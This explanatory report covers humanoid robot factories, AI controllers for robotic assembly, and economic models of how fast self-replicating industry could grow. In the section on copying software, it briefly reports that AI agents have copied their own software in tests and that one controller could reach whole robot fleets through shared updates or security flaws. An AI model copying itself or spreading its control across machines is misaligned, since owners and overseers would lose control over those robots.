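The electric-car maker XPeng started its humanoid robot production line on 8 September 2026. An IRON robot went through automated final assembly and walked off the line by itself, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026). XPeng says it has automated more than 80 per cent of the line's core manufacturing processes.

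This percentage counts processes rather than hours of work, and it leaves out any process XPeng doesn't regard as core. A line could reach 80 per cent and still need people for slow jobs such as threading cables through a robot's wrist. XPeng's launch announcement didn't give output or the number of workers. According to Gasgoo's *XPENG Robot Production Line Officially Activated* (2026), mass production is due to start at the end of 2026 and deliveries to customers in 2027.

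IRON's first jobs will be in XPeng's own stores and industrial parks, where it will greet customers, guide visitors, carry out inspections and handle small items. These jobs don't include building more IRONs. The factory that makes IRON is an automated plant, and the same principle could be used to make other products, such as coffee machines.

Agile Robots, a company that grew out of German aerospace research, uses robots in Munich to assemble other robots, including its humanoid, Agile ONE. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* that people still assemble the hands and do the final assembly. The company aims to ship thousands of units in 2026. Koetsier doesn't break that figure down by type of robot, and Agile Robots also sells arms and whole factory systems, so the figure probably isn't for humanoids alone.

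In March 2025, the Californian start-up Figure announced a plant called BotQ, whose first line had a planned capacity of up to 12,000 humanoids a year. The company said that its own humanoids would help build others there. This is the plan closest to replication in form, because the worker and the product would be the same kind of machine. Figure did not say at the time what share of the assembly its humanoids would take over.

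| Factory | Output | Does the product help build itself? | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANUC, Japan | About 50 arms a day in 2003 | Yes, arms build arms | Supplying and maintaining the line |
| Tesla, Fremont | Several hundred a week in August 2026 | No reported case | Assembly, supervision and repairs; number unpublished |
| XPeng, Guangzhou | No figure at the launch | No; first jobs are in stores and business parks | Up to a fifth of core processes, plus the rest of the work |
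| Agile Robots, Munich | Thousands of units of all kinds planned for 2026 | Robots build robots, but the models at work are unclear | Hands and final assembly |
| Figure, California | Capacity of 12,000 a year announced in 2025 | Planned | Share not announced |

### Suppliers and governments

Carmakers can order many proven parts from a catalogue, but Musk told investors in July 2026 that for Optimus "there is no supply chain", according to a transcript on AllMind. Tesla has therefore had to develop suppliers or make the parts itself. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) lists actuators, hands, motors, circuit boards and sensors among the parts that need new designs, and reports that Tesla has been auditing possible suppliers in China.

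Tesla's Optimus robot would cost much more to build without Chinese suppliers. In 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for an earlier version cost about $46,000 with those suppliers and $131,000 without them. China also makes most of the world's rare-earth magnets. After it began requiring export licences for some of them in April 2025, Musk said the resulting delay had affected Optimus.

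Other parts come from elsewhere. Japanese companies such as Harmonic Drive Systems have long led the market in precision gearboxes. Tesla has chosen Samsung of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan to make AI5, the chip it plans to put into Optimus around April 2027. Agile Robots combines German engineering with Chinese suppliers.

Tesla is trying to bring more of this in-house. In its second-quarter filing, it reported progress on sites and equipment for making solar cells and semiconductors. A chip plant would raise the company's parts closure, but Tesla would then depend on outside suppliers for the plant's machines, such as the lithography tools that print circuits on silicon.

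China's government has given humanoid production the most deliberate support. In November 2023 its industry ministry called for mass production by 2025 and a secure supply chain by 2027. In 2025 the state announced a venture fund, meant to reach one trillion yuan (about $138 billion), for robotics, AI and other advanced technology. Local governments offer companies money and premises. The state also buys the robots, and Reuters found that its purchases of humanoids and related technology rose from 4.7 million yuan in 2023 to 214 million in 2024.

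The support may have attracted more companies than the market can sustain. In November 2025, China's main planning agency warned of a bubble, with more than 150 companies making humanoids, many of them similar. Some of these companies still attract private investors, and XPeng's robotics business recently raised over $900 million.

South Korea set up an alliance of companies and universities in 2025 to develop humanoids. The United States has relied more on private money. In September 2025 its Commerce Department opened an investigation into whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. Such investigations can lead to tariffs, which might encourage companies to make more parts at home but would also raise the price of the imported machines they need to make them. These governments want industries that can sell robots, and an industry can do that without making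 every part and machine it uses.

### Is Optimus a von Neumann machine?

Musk said Optimus will be the first von Neumann machine in reply to a user on X who wondered whether SpaceX's plans to launch computing hardware were how von Neumann probes start. Finviz reports that he answered yes and described the robot as "capable of building civilization by itself on any viable planet". Teslarati treats this as a forecast, which is fair because Musk wrote that Optimus "will be" such a machine.

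A robot that did this with no help from Earth would need all four kinds of closure. The present Optimus has almost none:

- **Parts:** factories full of other machines make its components.
- **Materials:** people and heavy machinery mine and refine everything that goes into it.
- **Energy:** it runs on a battery that needs outside power. Tesla sells solar panels and large batteries, so the company could supply part of an answer, but the robot doesn't make either.
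- **Control:** people plan production, supervise the robots at work and mend the broken ones. In July Musk himself said that no humanoid could yet do generalised tasks.

On a more charitable interpretation, Optimus only has to operate the equipment, like Bradley's factons. The whole settlement then replicates, including its mines, furnaces, machine tools and robots, with Optimus as one component. This is a sensible design, but "by itself" no longer describes it, because somebody has to land the first furnaces and machine tools, along with either a chip plant or a large supply of chips.

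### What would bring the industry closer

Furnaces and chip plants already exist on Earth. A country's factories can't make their own workers, as Friedman's critics objected, but a humanoid robot that could do ordinary factory jobs would answer much of that objection. Making more of them would not require a miniature factory that makes everything, because the robots could take over jobs in existing factories.

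For this reason, a general-purpose robot with good hands would bring the industry closer to replication than another highly automated assembly line would. XPeng could automate the last fifth of its core processes and still depend on people in every mine and gearbox factory that supplies it. Robots that could do those jobs would reduce the need for human labour at every step.

Such robots would also have to last long enough. Suppose a robot works for L hours before it wears out, at a speed s compared with a person, and that making one robot takes h hours of human work, counting its share of repairs. The number of replacements whose labour it can supply is:

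R = L × s / h

If R is below 1, a workforce of robots shrinks with each generation, as the frog-cell balls did. A robot that works 20 hours a day at human speed and wears out after a month supplies 600 hours of work. If h is 500 hours, as estimated earlier, R is 1.2. At half human speed, R falls to 0.6, but if the slower robot lasts a year, R is 7.3. The estimate of h could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and the formula ignores wear on all the other machines. Still, these results suggest that Musk's worry about robots wearing out in a month matters as much for replication as for sales.

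Repairs are a problem too. "The robot does not have self-repair," Musk told shareholders on 3 December 2026, according to the Korean site iNews24. Robots could partly make up for this by repairing each other. Replacing a worn finger is a much smaller job than building a hand, but it requires much the same dexterity, so it would be a good early test.

A harder test would be for Optimus to assemble hands and actuators on its own production line, unsupervised, with output holding up after Tesla moved the human workers elsewhere. No humanoid maker has reported anything like this. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy, because it doesn't have a large fleet of robots already collecting data, as it does with cars. At 1,000 a week, building them would take 10 to 20 weeks.

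Musk expects Tesla to solve the problems with AI, durability and design around the end of 2027. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that the first customers would use the robots for industrial work. These customers could include suppliers of motors, gears and castings, but each would have to decide that the robots were cheaper and more reliable than its current workers. As long as people do most of the work at those suppliers, adding robots to the line in Fremont will do little to speed up robot production.

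## AI as the controller of replication

Besides moving parts, people in a robot factory decide what to do when a gear won't go in or a delivery is late. A factory that replicated without people would need a machine to make those decisions. In 1980 NASA's team expected the necessary machine intelligence to take two or three decades to develop. It has taken longer, but the robot-control models of 2025 and 2026 can at least attempt a large part of the job.

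### What the controller has to do

Robot hands are a good example, because people still assemble them at Agile Robots. If robots were to build a hand without help, their controller would have to:

1. Plan the build. The cables have to go through the fingers before the covers go on.
2. See and handle the parts, such as a small screw lying the wrong way round in a tray.
3. Notice errors. A plug that is only halfway in looks much like one that is fully in.
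4. Repair the damage, both to the unfinished hand and to the robots doing the work.
5. Order supplies before the bearings run out.
6. Redesign the hand when something is missing. If only a thicker bearing is available, the finger around it has to change too.

The laboratory replicators left most of this to people, who fed in the modules at MIT and steered the robots at Columbia.

### Why fixed programs need a prepared workspace

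A fixed program sends a gripper to stored positions, so every part has to be where the programmer expected it. Car factories arrange this with trays, clamps and feeders. The Johns Hopkins robot relied on painted lines, and it made grasping errors when someone had misplaced a part. A self-replicating system would also have to copy each clamp and feeder it used.

Robots can fail to assemble a product even when their movements are planned from the exact starting position of every part. In *FurnitureVLA*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated two robot arms assembling three IKEA products. They gave a motion planner the exact position of every part, then replayed the planned movements without corrections. This worked 99 per cent of the time for a small side table, 62 per cent for a shelf and 37 per cent for a chair. A fixed plan can't adjust if a heavy panel slips slightly in the gripper.

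### From camera images to movements

Most of the new robot controllers are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA is a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from images and text, then train it on recordings of robots at work, many of them steered by people.

Ma and colleagues used π0.5, a widely tested VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Their version runs in a loop:

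1. Cameras in front of the arms, behind them and on the wrists take pictures. The model receives these, the current position of the arms and an instruction for one step of the assembly.
2. The model predicts the next 50 movements. Each is a list of 14 numbers, which give the position and angle of both grippers and how far each should open.
3. The arms carry out the first 10 movements, or 25 for the shelf. At ten movements a second, this takes between one and two and a half seconds.
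4. The cameras take new pictures, and the model predicts again.

If a panel slips, the slip shows up in the next pictures and the model can correct for it, but the model only reacts to what has already happened. Aida, Amer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cortex 2.0* that a VLA picks its next action without comparing possible futures, so small errors build up over a long task. Their employer, the robotics company Sereact, has built a system that generates several possible futures, scores them and follows the best one.

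Google DeepMind uses a slower planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, to direct the vision-language-action model (VLA). The planner breaks a request into steps, passes them to the VLA and tracks progress (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). It can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, but building a humanoid robot would take hours.

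Ma and colleagues did without a planner, because the order of assembly was already fixed. They trained the VLA to output a fifteenth number, p, for its progress through the current step:

p = (i + u) / N

N is the number of actions in the step, i is the number already finished, and u is the completed fraction of the current one. Halfway through the second of three actions, p is (1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5. When p stays above 0.95, the system moves to the next instruction.

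### Assembly tests

The table gives the success rates for whole pieces of furniture in simulation, as percentages:

| Controller | Side table | Shelf | Chair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan with exact starting positions | 99 | 62 | 37 | 66 |
| π0.5 with no furniture training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 trained on each assembly as a whole | 91 | 11 | 41 | 48 |
| π0.5 trained step by step, with GPT-6 Astra deciding when a step is finished | 7 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
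| π0.5 trained step by step, with the progress number | 98 | 85 | 56 | 80 |

The untrained model's scores of zero matter for replication because a self-replicating factory would involve thousands of different assembly jobs. Ma and colleagues needed 500 simulated demonstrations for each product to reach the figures in the last row.

GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest general models, looked at the scene once a second and judged whether the current step was complete. The same VLA moved the arms in the last two rows, so the drop from 80 to 6 per cent came from changing how the system decided when to start the next step.

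The team made 15 attempts at each product on real arms. The robot completed the side table in 73 per cent of attempts, or 93 per cent after the team added simulated demonstrations to its training. It completed the chair in 40 per cent. The conditions were fairly generous, because each part started within three centimetres of its usual place, and magnets replaced the screws, pulling the parts together once they were about a centimetre apart.

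A robot's parts must fit together much more tightly than that. When Ma and colleagues cut the permitted error in simulation to a quarter of its original value, to 2.5 millimetres for small parts and 5 for large ones, the average success rate fell from 80 to 18 per cent. The bearings in a robot's joints typically have to fit to within a few hundredths of a millimetre. Specialised machines routinely assemble parts this precisely, but they rely on clamps and guides that a general-purpose robot is supposed to do without.

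Most failures were physical. Of the 61 simulated attempts that failed at the default settings, 35 failed because of bad grasps and 16 because of misaligned parts. In the rest, the robot toppled or dropped something. Better planning alone would not have prevented many of these failures.

### Factories and unfamiliar rooms

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes training π0.5 to do a single job in a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. Two arms had to take a transparent bag containing a manual and a cable from a pile, put it into a box beside the product and push it flat so that the lid would close. The team controlled the lighting, fixed the box and the bin in place, and collected 2,535 demonstrations, totaling about ten hours.

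The final success rate still "did not meet expectations". In 65 per cent of the failed attempts, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product, and in 23 per cent the robot picked up more than one bag. A person would shake the bag first to settle the contents, but the team had to drop this step, partly because the model has no memory and so performs repeated motions poorly.

Companies report much higher rates for picking and sorting. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a 96 per cent success rate in a trial with Mercedes-Benz, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). An Apollo 2 humanoid, made by the US company Apptronik, took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed them. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that the trial ran on working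 lines in Hungary and Germany, and that DeepMind did not disclose its length, the number of attempts or the line speed.

Laying out parts is relevant to replication, although it is not assembly. People put the right parts in the right places for the Johns Hopkins robot before each run. If the 96 per cent success rate applies to each bracket, the kitting robot would complete a kit of 20 without an error only 44 per cent of the time.

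The Chinese company Xiaomi has reported 98 per cent for some tasks in its car factory after four months of improvements, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). As those four months show, such figures describe a robot that engineers have adapted to one place.

Success rates fall when the surroundings or the objects change. The American company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 unfamiliar homes, where robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed 56 per cent of the trials. A version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9 per cent.

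*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) compares several models on a cheap robot arm. The models moved a pen in 70 to 95 per cent of attempts but sorted objects by colour in at most 10 per cent. On 11 tasks from *RoboChallenge* (2025), a public test that uses real robots, π0.5 succeeded 12.7 per cent of the time. A newer model reached 33.6 per cent, according to *StarVLA-α* (2026). Physical Intelligence has since described a successor to π0.5 in *π0.7* (2026), so π0.5's scores are not the limit of what VLAs can do.

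Weight is a particular problem because cameras can't detect it. *PhyDEX* (2026) tested three models on handling objects whose weight was sometimes uneven or shifting. Each succeeded in fewer than 10 per cent of attempts, and none completed a task in which the destination moved. A half-full tray of bolts or a motor with a loose cable would cause similar trouble in a factory.

### Knowing what to do

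General AI models are much better at working out what a task requires. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), π0.5 put a named object in the right place in 95 per cent of attempts, but failed every time it had to work out which object was needed, such as the glue for mending a mug. A system called Pigey succeeded in all 20 attempts at each kind of task.

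In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) let a general-purpose AI agent control a robot without training it for the task. The agent looks at the scene, writes a short program, runs it on the robot and revises it after seeing what happened. It succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time in seven of eight task set-ups, which included precise work, fast movements and soft objects.

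This seems hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's 6 per cent on the furniture. One likely reason for the difference is that Astra could only control when another model started the next step, whereas Jia and colleagues' agent could change the movements themselves. The furniture also required up to seven consecutive steps, all of which had to succeed.

### Long tasks and recovery from errors

Small failure rates add up quickly over several steps. When Ma and colleagues tested the four steps separately on the real side table, each succeeded at least 93 per cent of the time. If each step had a 93 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, all four would succeed about 75 per cent of the time, which is close to the 73 per cent that the team measured for the full sequence.

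A controller that can correct its own errors does much better. Suppose a build has n steps, each step fails with probability f, and the controller notices and repairs a share r of the failures. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is:

P = (1 − f × (1 − r))ⁿ

If building a robot takes 200 steps and each step has a 2 per cent chance of failure, the rate in Xiaomi's best tasks, only 1.8 per cent of builds succeed without repairs. If the controller repairs 90 per cent of the failures, 67 per cent of builds succeed, and repairing 99 per cent raises that to 96 per cent. Repairing 90 per cent of failures therefore helps as much as cutting the failure rate of the robot's hands to a tenth.

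Robots can already correct some of their mistakes. Ma and colleagues saw their robot open its gripper, adjust its position and grasp a chair seat again, which they attribute to similar corrections in the human demonstrations. At Siemens, the team recorded 242 demonstrations of recovery from mistakes, but some of the robot's attempts to recover still failed. Errors that show up only later, such as a cracked gear inside a closed joint, are harder still, and finding them would require testing equipment.

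### A replication run by an AI model

The replication demonstrations at Johns Hopkins, Cornell, MIT and Columbia relied on fixed programs, movements planned in advance or human operators for control. None used a VLA or a general AI agent as the controller.

Columbia's trilobite is probably the easiest machine to put under AI control, because its operator steers it with only three commands. Jia and colleagues' agent already works with camera images and a set of robot commands. With a camera above the floor, a similar agent built on today's models could plausibly replace the operator.

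For such a demonstration to count as replication under AI control, people could supply and scatter the modules but would then have to leave the robots alone. The AI would have to find the modules, check each connection, deal with failures, separate the copy, and then use the copy to build a third robot. The team should also report every attempt and every human intervention, since a video of one success would be weak evidence of reliability.

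The AI would probably run on a computer elsewhere. The system would still have control closure, but the computer, like the supply of modules, would be part of the robots' Rahmen, the surroundings they depend on. In a more complete version, the AI would run on the robots and they would load it onto each copy, which is the job of von Neumann's copier.

### AI that designs robots and plans factories

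AI has designed working robots for more than 25 years, though mostly simple ones. In 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack, then at Brandeis University, used an evolutionary program to design small crawling machines. A 3D printer made the bodies, and people added the motors. In 2023 a group including Sam Kriegman, who also worked on the xenobots, reported a program that designed a walking robot in 26 seconds on an ordinary computer. The researchers then moulded its soft body.

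These programs looked for a shape that moves well. A self-replicating factory would more often need a substitute for a missing part, such as a gearbox made from a different metal. Its AI would have to predict whether the gearbox would wear out and whether the factory's machines could make it. Finding a shape that crawls well in simulation is little evidence that an AI could predict either.

AI may improve a robot's controller sooner than its body. Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon model served as a simulation engine and sped up development of Gemini Robotics 2.5, EconoTimes reports. The Chinese robot maker Unitree is developing an AI system that would let its humanoids improve without human engineers, according to TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids*. If the improvements are in software, the robots could get better at their work without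 new parts.

Routine factory planning takes less intelligence than finding a substitute for a missing part. Since the 1960s, manufacturers have used software that compares a production target with a list of parts and works out what to order and when. This works as long as every part is available. When one isn't, engineers and buyers have to find an alternative, and an AI controlling replication would have to do the same.

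### Copying software and copying bodies

Von Neumann's machine had to copy its instructions as well as build a body. For a robot with an AI controller, copying the instructions is much faster than building the body.

HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports that Amazon runs an AI model with 62 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) on 500 robots. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 124 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 17 minutes. The same site gives Counterpoint Research's estimate that companies shipped 16,000 humanoids worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, or about seven an hour. At that rate, the industry ships about two robots in the time it takes to transfer one copy of the model.

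The robot also needs a computer that can run the model, or a fast connection to one. A robot with a connection doesn't need its own copy of the model. An operator who changes the model in the data centre changes the behaviour of every robot that uses it.

Adapting an AI model to a different robot body takes relatively little time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes a model that can control robots "of any shape or size". According to Parada, adapting an earlier model, which runs on the robot itself, to a new two-armed robot takes a few hours and usually fewer than 200 examples. Building a factory for a new robot takes months or years, and the factory then has to make each robot from new parts.

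Control of existing robots could therefore spread faster than the number of robots can grow. Companies shipped just over 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026. Building another 38,000 at the third-quarter rate would take about seven months, but a software update could reach all the existing ones within a day if they all accepted it.

The robots would not all accept the same update, because they come from different companies and run different software. The largest supplier, China's AgiBot, had 28.8 per cent of the market in the third quarter, or about 4,600 robots. A shared model or update system would let one controller reach more robots. AI agents have copied their own software in tests, and some robot fleets have had security flaws that affected many machines at once.

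An owner can use the same update system to correct a fault across the fleet just as quickly. Copying a controller adds no arms, motors or batteries, so once it runs on every robot it can reach, further growth depends on how fast factories can build new robots.

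## How fast replicating machines could multiply

When every machine in a population makes copies at a steady rate, the population grows exponentially. If it starts with N₀ machines, the number after a time t is:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

T is the doubling time, which is how long the population takes to double. With 100 machines at the start, the formula gives:

| Doubling time | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
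|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 409,600 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁸ |
| One year | 200 | 3,200 | 102,400 |
| Five years | 115 | 200 | 400 |

If each machine weighed 60 kilograms, 1.2 × 10²⁰ of them would weigh about a third as much as all the rock in the continents. Monthly doubling would therefore have to stop long before the fifth year. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that exponential growth is often the early part of an S-shaped curve, which later levels off. The practical questions for replicating machines are how short T could be and how many doublings could happen before growth slows.

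### When a line dies out

The formula assumes that the copies work. Suppose each machine makes k copies before it wears out, and a fraction p of them work well enough to reproduce. Each generation is then pk times as large as the last, so the line grows only if:

pk > 1

If each machine makes three copies and 30 per cent of them work, the average number of working copies per machine, pk, is 0.9, and 1,000 machines dwindle to about 350 after ten generations. If 40 per cent work, pk is 1.2, and the 1,000 machines grow to about 6,200.

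A robot's ability to correct its own mistakes has a large effect on p. In the earlier example of a 200-step build, repairing 90 per cent of the errors raised p from 1.8 to 67 per cent. Each robot would need to make at least 56 copies to keep the line going without repairs, but only two with them.

A line of machines can survive and still grow slowly. If a generation lasts G years, the doubling time is G × ln 2 / ln(pk). With one-year generations, a pk of 2 gives a doubling time of one year, but a pk of 1.2 gives 3.8 years.

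### What imported parts do to growth

Incomplete closure can stop exponential growth altogether. Suppose a factory has a mass M and makes a share c of each new factory, so that (1 − c)M has to come from outside. If imports arrive at a fixed rate I, the number of new factories a year can't exceed:

I / ((1 − c) × M)

A 100-tonne factory with 96 per cent closure would need 4 tonnes of imports for each copy. Imports of 40 tonnes a year would therefore be enough for ten new factories a year, however many already exist.

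If one such factory can copy itself in a year, growth is exponential at first, reaching 16 factories after four years. Doubling again would take 64 tonnes of imports, but only 40 tonnes arrive each year, enough for ten new factories. The total therefore rises by ten a year from then on, assuming nobody saved the unused imports from the early years. After 20 years there are 176 factories, whereas complete closure would have produced just over a million. Raising closure to 99 per cent allows 40 new factories a year, which is faster but still linear. Wear eventually stops even linear growth. If each factory lasts 20 years and ten new ones open every year, the total levels off at 200.

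Growth can stay exponential if the imports grow too. A replicating industry could sell some of its products to buy more chips, but its suppliers would have to expand at the same pace. If chip production doubles every five years and each robot needs a fixed number of chips, the number of robots can't keep doubling every year. Forecasters who expect very fast growth therefore usually treat the suppliers as part of the replicating system.

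### The case for an industrial explosion

More factories are of limited use today without people to work in them. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI and dexterous robots could remove this limit by doing almost all skilled work. Factories would then make robots, which would build more factories, power plants and chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an industrial explosion. Both work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

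They estimate how soon a robot could pay for another one:

1. A good humanoid costs about $100,000 and replaces a worker who earns $50,000 a year.
2. It works almost around the clock, about five times as many hours as the worker, so its work is worth $250,000 a year.
3. Electricity, computing, maintenance and other costs take $25,000 of that.
4. The remaining $225,000 is a return of more than 200 per cent a year, enough to buy another robot in less than six months.

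If the owners reinvested everything, the number of robots could double in months. But this calculation shows how soon a robot can earn enough to buy a copy, which may be much sooner than a factory can build one. It also depends on a wage of $50,000, which would probably fall as robots competed for the same work. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that construction could limit growth at first. In a separate example, automated factories that can copy themselves in two years, and spend three-quarters of their capacity doing so, double in number about every two and a half years.

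Their colleagues Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, try to include the cost of the factories. They start with a similar payback time of five months, which rises to between one and two years when they add the cost of building new factories quickly. Replacing human engineers and managers with cheap AI lowers it to about a year.

As a check, they compare the output of American manufacturing with the value of its buildings and machinery. In 2022 it added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and machinery, so it would take about two years to produce as much value as they are worth. They expect better management by AI to cut this to a year or less. They call the work a rough research note, and at one point they put the initial doubling time at "a few years". The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, while solar panels, smartphones and electric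 cars have each doubled about every two years at times of high demand.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make. They estimate from the records of other industries that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the population, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings would take three years in total, and the next three would take 18 months. After 12 doublings, less than six years from the start, the population would be doubling every three weeks.

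If this pattern continued indefinitely, the number of robots would become infinite by the end of the sixth year. Ord, writing about AI that improves AI, shows that growth can't become infinite in this way if each cycle of the feedback loop takes some minimum time. A replicating industry has such a minimum because each new factory takes time to build and start up.

Both Forethought papers use biology to estimate an upper limit on replication speed. Two fruit flies can become about 200 in eight days. Rat populations, which Davidson and Hadshar use as a more cautious comparison, can double in about six weeks. They conclude that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks.

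The flies show that a complicated body can copy itself quickly, but a laboratory fly eats sugar and protein that other organisms have made. In Zuse's terms, it has a very rich Rahmen. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention duckweed, a floating plant that doubles in under two days. Duckweed is a better comparison because it needs little more than light, air, water and dissolved minerals, but it doesn't have to smelt steel or make computer chips.

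### Treating the economy as one replicator

In August 2026 Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, published a more detailed estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He assumes that AI can do any human job at a competitive cost, then asks how fast the whole economy could copy itself with existing production methods. His method comes partly from von Neumann, who also worked out the maximum growth rate of an economy that produces all its own inputs.

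The idea is easiest to see with a single industry. Suppose it uses up a share a of its output as materials and energy, spends a share d on replacing worn-out equipment, and needs equipment worth b for every dollar of annual output. If it reinvests the rest, its growth rate is:

g = (1 − a − d) / b

The doubling time is ln 2 / g. If a is 0.5, d is 0.1 and b is 0.5, then g is 0.8 a year and the industry doubles in about ten months. Binder solves the same problem for about 400 industries at once, using US government tables from 2017 that record what each industry buys from the others. Industries that need a lot of equipment, such as electricity generation, slow the growth of the rest.

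*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, a technical article by Binder, gives a doubling time between nine months and 1.2 years. This includes the cost of robots and computing, harder mining and some delay in construction. Making each robot and each unit of computing cost ten times as much does not change the doubling time much, because they are a small part of all the equipment the economy needs. In one example, spending some of the output on people lengthens the doubling time to between 1.2 and 2.2 years.

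The present economy could not reach this speed immediately, because it makes too few machine tools and too little metal. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, Binder finds that, under the most plausible assumptions, energy output would take four to five years to double and about two more years to double again. There would be tens of millions of robots within the first few years.

Part 2 also considers an automated sector that makes everything it needs. If investors put 13 per cent of GDP into it each year, the economy's total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1 per cent, output still doubles in about 12 years. Outside supplies only give this sector's growth a head start, whereas a factory with 96 per cent closure can grow only as fast as its imports allow.

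*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* assumes the economy adapts to cheap robot labour by doing without offices, using cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and bringing back some older production methods that needed more workers but less equipment. An engineer who commented on the article suggested also making the machines smaller, since many industrial processes run faster at a small scale. The engineer estimated that a self-copying machine shop at a fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks. Neither the engineer nor Binder has tested this with real machines.

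| Estimate | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Robots that pay for their own copies | Less than 6 months |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Automated factories, in a simple example | About 2.5 years |
| Davidson and Hadshar | Robots, at first | About 1 year |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* | A fully automated economy that reinvests everything | 9 months to 1.2 years |
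| *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* | Energy output, starting from today's US economy | 4–5 years, then about 2 |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* | A fully automated economy with adapted methods | 4 to 8 months |

The estimates cluster around a year, but they are not independent. Davidson commented on Binder's drafts, and all the estimates assume that robots can already do nearly every physical job. They are estimates of how fast growth could be after that point, and provide very little evidence about when robots will reach it.

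### Energy and metals

A power system has to produce the energy needed to make its own copies. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* uses the term "energy payback time" for how long it takes to produce enough for one copy. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days, and an economy that runs on such panels can't grow by more than 10 per cent a day.

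Binder estimates that present-day solar power has a payback time of about 1.6 years, including the factories and equipment behind it, which limits doubling to about once every 13 months. Fossil fuels would allow faster growth for a while, but cheap oil would run out after a few doublings, and burning enough coal to continue would be disastrous for the climate. Binder proposes a lightweight solar system, designed to last only a year, that could double in ten days to a month. Some of its parts, including the solar cells, are not yet in large-scale production.

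Sunlight would take longer to become a limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that capturing the sunlight on less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts would provide 100 times as much energy as people use now. Energy use would have to double fewer than seven times to reach that level.

Copper would run short sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that this much solar power would need 20 billion tonnes of copper, about three times the world's known and estimated deposits. They say miners could extract copper from poorer rock. But according to Binder's Part 1, below a concentration of about 0.1 per cent, copper atoms are usually locked inside the crystals of other minerals, and extracting them may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Average rock contains only 0.006 per cent copper.

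Binder also gives a better reply, which is to use aluminium instead of copper. An aluminium cable has to be thicker to carry the same current but weighs half as much, and aluminium ore is abundant. Mining makes up only about 1 per cent of US output, so even large increases in its cost would not slow the economy much.

### Chip plants and construction time

Binder's equipment data are averages for about 70 broad industries, so they can hide a machine that only one or two companies know how to make, such as the lithography tools for the most advanced chips. A commenter on Part 1 argued that chip production could be the main bottleneck for this reason. Binder replied that chip plants are a small share of the equipment required and that the industry could make up for long building times by starting more plants at once. Binder also acknowledged not having studied the question in detail.

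Starting more chip plants won't speed up production if they all wait for tools from the same supplier. As another commenter suggested, robots could use older types of chip, which would be easier to produce in large numbers. It is less clear whether those chips could run a capable AI model.

Construction delays matter more as growth gets faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a lead time of one to three years for new power plants and high-tech factories. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, one of the fastest, took less than a year. Part 3 shows the effect with a simple equation. If an economy would grow at a rate a with no delay, and new equipment takes τ years to start working, the actual rate g satisfies:

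g = a × e^(−gτ)

Suppose a factory takes six months to build. An economy that would double every ten months without this delay takes 14 months instead, and one that would double every month takes three and a half. An economy can therefore double in weeks only if builders can also finish factories in weeks.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that improved software can go straight back into AI research, while better hardware usually has to wait years for manufacturing and construction. They add that experiments, supply chains and regulation might slow technological progress even if AI were superhuman. This caution comes partly from Davidson, a co-author who thinks an industrial explosion is likely to be fast.

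### Falling returns and work that robots can't do

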